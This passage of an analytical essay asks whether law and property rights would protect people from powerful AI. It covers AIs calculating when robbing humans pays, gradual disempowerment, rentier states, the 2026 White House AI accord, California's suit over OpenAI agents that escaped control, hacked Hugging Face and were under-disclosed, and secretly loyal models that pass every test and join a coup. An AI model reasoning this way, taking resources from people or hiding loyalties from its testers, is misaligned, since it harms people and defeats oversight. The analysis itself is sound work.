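Salib and Goldstein think this could remain true long after AIs are better than people at every job. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would lose her $500 in legal fees, so she gains by paying a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use the chips for something more valuable. But if it is short of energy, which people also need to live, it may do better to take the energy and let them die.

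Assadi's argument requires several AIs with reason to worry about one another. Such AIs might keep the peace even if they wanted nothing that people sell, including labor. Salib and Goldstein instead treat all AIs as one player, which might keep the peace because it needs human workers. Neither argument gives a single AI, or a perfectly united group of AIs, a reason to respect human property if it has no use for people.

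### Would other AIs see it as theft?

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs could respect one another's property and ignore everyone else's. People don't consider a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn. Two AIs could likewise agree on what belongs to each of them without accepting that people own most of the Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. They expect that people would soon hold almost all the power because the mice could not make anyone obey, though nobody could predict exactly how the arrangement would end.

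Assadi answers this kind of comparison by pointing out that animals cannot understand an offer. In an example he takes from the researcher Katja Grace, people might pay ants to clean the insides of pipes if ants could understand the offer. People can make contracts with AIs, and AIs may spend years working under human property law before human labour loses its value.

Filan replied that people kill animals for food even though animals plainly try to avoid death, and even though AIs might one day treat people the same way. Assadi said that animals kill one another and so do not take part in any rule against killing. He added that most people have never thought about the example they are setting for AIs, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming.

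People already own almost everything, while mice have never owned property, so mice are a poor guide to the situation AIs would start in. The comparison is more useful for the case where people can no longer defend what they own. If AIs came to see robbing people the way farmers see collecting eggs, an AI that did it would not look dangerous to other AIs.

### How much risk would stop an AI?

The LessWrong post *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* begins by suggesting that a stronger party would take people's property if the property, minus the cost of stealing it, was worth more than anything people might produce with it. The risk that the stronger party could be the next to lose its property is a further cost.

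Suppose an AI owns property worth 100 and could gain 10 by joining other AIs in robbing people. It would use the 10 at once, so only its original 100 would be at risk later. Each percentage point added to the risk of losing that 100 means an expected loss of 1, so the AI will hold back only if the robbery raises the risk by more than ten percentage points.

The increase in risk depends on what rule the other AIs follow afterwards. If they decide that the strong may rob the weak, a newer model might face a 40 percent chance of losing everything, and an older, weaker model an 80 percent chance. If they continue to rob only people, neither model is in any more danger than before. The table shows how much the risk rises for each model, depending on how sure it is that the others will rob only people.

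| Confidence in "people only" | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 points | 32 points |
| 80% | 8 points | 16 points |
| 90% | 4 points | 8 points |

Both models hold back at 60 percent and join in at 90 percent. At 80 percent, the newer model would gain 2 on balance by joining in, but the older one would lose 6. If the older models then refused to work, as Assadi suggests they might, and the newer model lost more than 2 as a result, it would hold back too.

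The amount people own also matters. If people still held most of the world's wealth, the same AI might gain 200 by robbing them, and even the certainty of losing its own 100 later would not deter it. If it could gain only 1, an increase of just over one percentage point in the risk of that loss would be enough to deter it.

Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually. On these numbers, people would be safer once their share had become small, and in most danger while they still owned nearly everything and AIs had just become strong enough to take it. But at that stage people might still have useful work to sell and some ability to fight back, so the incentives Salib and Goldstein describe would be strongest then.

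### Secure owners among people without rights

A rule that protects only some owners can last a long time. Venice's nobles took the galley trade from commoners without putting their own property rights in doubt. In 1785 Catherine the Great promised Russian nobles that nobody would take their estates without a trial, while their serfs had no legal right to own land. Nobles could treat serfs as they liked without feeling less secure, because they did not expect to become serfs themselves.

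The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi, because they had treaties with the United States and many had adopted American farming methods. In 1832 Georgia began giving Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery, and the federal government later forced most of the Cherokee to move west. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, since it made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and worsened costly wars. But this harm came from dealings with other outsiders, and white Georgians had little reason to think that the government would take their own farms next.

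Assadi gives a better example, Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and accepted discrimination against Jews. Niemöller had misjudged where the persecution would stop, and he turned against the regime when it began to target Christians with recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

The Nazis could extend their persecution of Jews by changing how much Jewish ancestry counted. A line between AIs and people would be harder to move in this way, because few AIs would be close to it. The claim that only people would be robbed is therefore easier to believe than similar claims based on many of the distinctions people have drawn among themselves. The claim would be less believable if AIs had already robbed older models, or if they justified robbing people by saying that people were useless.

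Hanson's advice to bring machines into ordinary society might help even if no AI expected to be robbed next. Suppose the AI that could gain 10 had also lent people 12, secured by their houses. If the robbery wiped out the loan, the AI would lose 2 overall by taking part. But the other AIs could win it over by repaying its loan out of what they seized.

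## Could most people be excluded from an AI-era ruling coalition?

Even AI systems that always obey could leave most people without protection, because the people who command them might no longer need anyone else. The dominant coalition could then consist of the owners of the leading AI companies and their chips, the politicians who can give those companies orders, and whoever controls the armed forces. Past elites usually widened access when outsiders could offer them something or threaten them, and AI could take away much of outsiders' ability to do either.

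Suppose a government raises 100 a year, 80 of it from taxes on wages. Workers threaten to strike for a year unless it spends 20 on them. The strike would cost the government 80, so it does better to pay. If machines do most of the work and taxes on wages bring in only 5, it does better to let them strike.

### What citizens can withhold

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence in this way without a coup or a revolt by machines. Citizens influence a state deliberately, for example by voting, but also without trying to, because it needs them to work, pay taxes, staff its offices and fight. Even a totalitarian ruler needs human police, who may refuse an order. The paper suggests that this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because every society has had it.

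Most people could be excluded without anyone intending it. A company that waits for human approval may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps human soldiers may fall behind one that replaces them with AI. Elections could continue while politicians rely on AI to draft laws and explain what they mean. People might live comfortably but decide less and less, or, in a worse outcome, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

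A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, points out that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stopped short of replacing most workers, people would keep much of their leverage. Being needed also doesn't guarantee rights. Russian serfs grew most of the country's food and filled its army, yet they had almost no rights. It is less clear whether people who already have rights would lose them once nobody needed their work.

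*The intelligence curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on what governments and companies would stop paying for. A government funded by taxes on wages benefits from good schools, because educated workers earn more. If its money came from AI instead, schools would only be an expense. Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to govern their people badly.

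### What oil states show

A ruler with oil money can do without most taxes and use the money to keep the army and other elites loyal. Political scientists call a country that depends on such income a rentier state.

Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more dependent on oil were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect on average. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only after the 1970s, when many governments took over foreign oil companies and kept more of the revenue. Most published studies find some political harm, but a substantial minority find none or find it only under certain conditions.

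Norway and Botswana are the best-known exceptions. Norway had been a democracy for decades when companies struck oil there in 1969. Botswana has held competitive elections since independence in 1966, before its diamond mines opened, and its ruling party left office after losing the 2024 election. The model in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013) fits both cases. In it, limits on leaders need to be in place before a windfall, because leaders who faced few limits beforehand have little reason to accept any afterwards.

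*It's the rents, stupid!* attributes the resource curse to patronage and struggles over rents, and recommends "impartiality enhancing institutions", which sound much like impersonal rules. It also treats institutions as a result of people's incentives. If that is right, a country can't copy Norway's laws and expect powerful people to obey them.

Today's democracies would receive the windfall from AI with courts and elections already in place, which is encouraging. But Norway is a limited test of whether those institutions would hold, because its government still collects most of its budget from outside the oil industry and still needs nurses and soldiers. No oil state has managed without human labour. Qatar comes closer to managing without its citizens' labour, since they are only about a tenth of its residents and foreigners do most of the work.

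Qatar's citizens have free health care and well-paid government jobs, but little say in how the country is run. In Equatorial Guinea, which also has oil, most people stayed poor under a president who took power in 1979. Whether people without political power are rich or poor therefore depends largely on what their rulers choose to do.

### Could voters keep what they have?

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, argues that democracies could redistribute more easily after full automation. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage work, and this reason would disappear. Growth would also help, because if the economy became ten times larger, a tenth of its output would be enough to pay everyone their present income.

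Voters would only need to keep the rights they already have. But an election removes a government only if the losers leave, and they usually leave partly because officials and soldiers would stop obeying them if they stayed. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, parliament was able to vote it down partly because many soldiers and police were slow to carry out his orders. The Constitutional Court later gave them some of the credit. If AI systems had held those jobs, the result might have depended on whether their developers had told them to put the law or the president first.

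Competition between companies and between countries could also protect people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support safeguards now, while none of them knows who will win. Rival parties in Massachusetts reached a similar conclusion about bank charters, and so did the nobles of Venice, but the nobles protected only one another and shut everyone else out. Rivalry helps outsiders only if at least one rival gains from their support. Elections can make that support valuable, because a company that fears a competitor's friends in government has a reason to court voters.

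Trammell and Patel suggest that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that AI might let many more people do great damage, for instance by engineering a virus. They hope societies can find a safer way to keep power widely shared, and compare this to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit.

If many ordinary people could start an epidemic, they would become what North and colleagues call violence specialists, though Trammell and Patel do not use the term. A coalition would have strong reasons to disarm them, and AI surveillance would make that easier. If it failed, peace would depend on all of them holding back. Two armed leaders can each be deterred by what they would lose, but some of those millions of people would almost certainly have little to lose.

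### Who would own the machines?

People could also stay in the coalition as owners. If everyone had a large enough share in the AI economy, they would receive rents without working. Trammell and Patel show how far the United States is from this using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022.

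The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and automation adds little to the value of an ordinary house. The largest gains may go to private companies, in which few people can invest. These companies' share of US corporate capital was 8 percent in 2000 and has since risen to 19 percent.

Even if ordinary people started with half of all capital, their share might shrink. Suppose they spend everything their capital earns, while the owners of the other half reinvest enough to grow theirs by 15 percent a year. After ten years, ordinary people would own only a fifth of the total. They would be no poorer than before, but they would have much less influence over what the economy produces.

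Trammell and Patel therefore recommend a progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They also want to make it easier for small investors to pool their savings. The main difficulty is that capital can leave. Investors might respond to a higher tax by sending all their new investment abroad. If capital earns 5 percent a year, they would need about a decade to hold twice as much abroad as at home. If it earns 100 percent, they would need a year or less. A tax haven might then outgrow the countries trying to punish it, and even threaten them militarily.

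Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes two claims in the essay: that labour's share of income will fall to zero, and that a global capital tax is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht separates questions that the debate tends to conflate, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* is more hopeful about the value of what people create for one another, but says this might be wishful thinking. Trammell and Patel accept that wages could rise if some important goods still required people, and their forecast depends on machines being able to do essentially everything.

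A public dividend depends on continued political support. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans still receive a dividend every year, probably because politicians fear the voters. People who live on a dividend have to rely on courts and votes to protect it, whereas a general who loses his rent can threaten to fight.

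Owning shares directly would give people a better legal claim, and Trammell and Patel think that spreading ownership itself is the way to spread power. But the public could own most of a company and still be unable to direct it. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owns a small minority of Meta's shares but controls most of the votes, because his shares carry extra votes.

### Do common rules bind AI companies today?

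The leading AI companies do not yet form a ruling coalition, and the reports on recent attempts to regulate them do not use North and colleagues' theory, so any comparison with limited and open access orders is an inference. Still, the companies' response to rules is easier to observe now, while governments, workers and voters all have leverage over them.

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describe its commitments as voluntary. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord is "morally binding", provides for internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and leaves room for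 a later federal law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump supported building data centres rapidly despite local concerns, and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

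The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
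| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

Stan notes that the promises are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI computing power, have not signed.

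The accord looks more like a bargain between named elites than an impersonal rule. It covers only the companies that signed it, not every company that builds powerful AI, and it came with support for something they wanted. All six companies accepted the same terms, and breaking them could hurt a company's business, because the government buys AI and can make it harder to build data centres. But whether the government applies that pressure depends on what the president wants, and a company on good terms with him might escape it.

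California has used a general law instead. On 16 November, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state relies partly on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to pay $2,500 for every violation.

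The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times but disclosed only 27 cases. If a court found one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company deceived. If a court did that and found a million deceived users, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

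OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He was in effect complaining that California is applying a general law selectively. The state could answer that the Hugging Face attack was unusually serious. A better test of selective enforcement will be whether the state treats other companies the same way after similar incidents.

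A court also needs to know what happened, so even a strict law will do little to restrain a company that can withhold the evidence. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

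Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already delayed some training.

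A company that delays alone may lose ground to its rivals, so it has a selfish reason to want a law that delays everyone. Such a law could also hurt smaller competitors if only the largest companies could afford to comply. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The proposal would regulate how companies build AI but would not give the public a share in owning it.

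Voters may decide whether any of this becomes law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation had largely stalled, but the midterm elections showed voters were unhappy about AI. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and could pass a bill, though Trump may oppose it. People can still put pressure on AI companies through elections. If Wiens's argument about oil applies to AI, the best time to do so is now, while the companies and the government still need them.

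### Who would command an automated army?

An army of obedient machines would satisfy part of the third doorstep condition, because one organisation could control all the weapons. Such an army could also remove the main restraint on whoever gave the orders. Forethought describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power.

First, a president or general could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to him alone. This could happen even if no one planned a coup. A government that feared a foreign attack might rush robots into service with instructions to obey both the law and the president, without making clear which takes priority.

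Second, AI could be secretly loyal to someone. The head of an AI company might order its AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then build it into their successors. If the army later bought those models to run its robots, the robots could pass every test and still take part in a coup.

Third, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons or break into military computers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run between one and ten billion copies of a human-level system, if AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. It thinks all three dangers depend on AI much more capable than what existed in April 2025, when it was writing.

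One safeguard Forethought proposes is to buy military AI from several independent suppliers. Suppose there are three, and each supplier's machines have a one in ten chance of being secretly loyal to the same plotter. If a coup needs machines from at least two suppliers, the plotter has about a 3 percent chance of having enough, compared with 10 percent if the army had only one supplier. But Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when other forces did not intervene. If one supplier's machines are enough, the chance rises to 27 percent. Having several suppliers therefore helps only if the other machines would try to stop the plotter's. It helps less if all three suppliers build on the same underlying model, or if all their machines must obey the same president.

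Forethought therefore also proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that the legislature should have its own experts to check the executive. *A red line and oversight framework for government AI* suggests conditions that a company could write into its contracts with governments. They would require appropriate human control over each use of force against a target. Defences against incoming munitions would be exempt, presumably because people react too slowly to operate them. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance. A government that disliked these terms could turn to another supplier, so the terms would be more effective if every supplier insisted on them or the law required them.

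Machines that reliably refused illegal orders might be safer than human soldiers, who have often followed a popular general into a coup. But whoever could retrain them could also change which orders they refused. If the president could do this alone, he would control the army regardless of the law.
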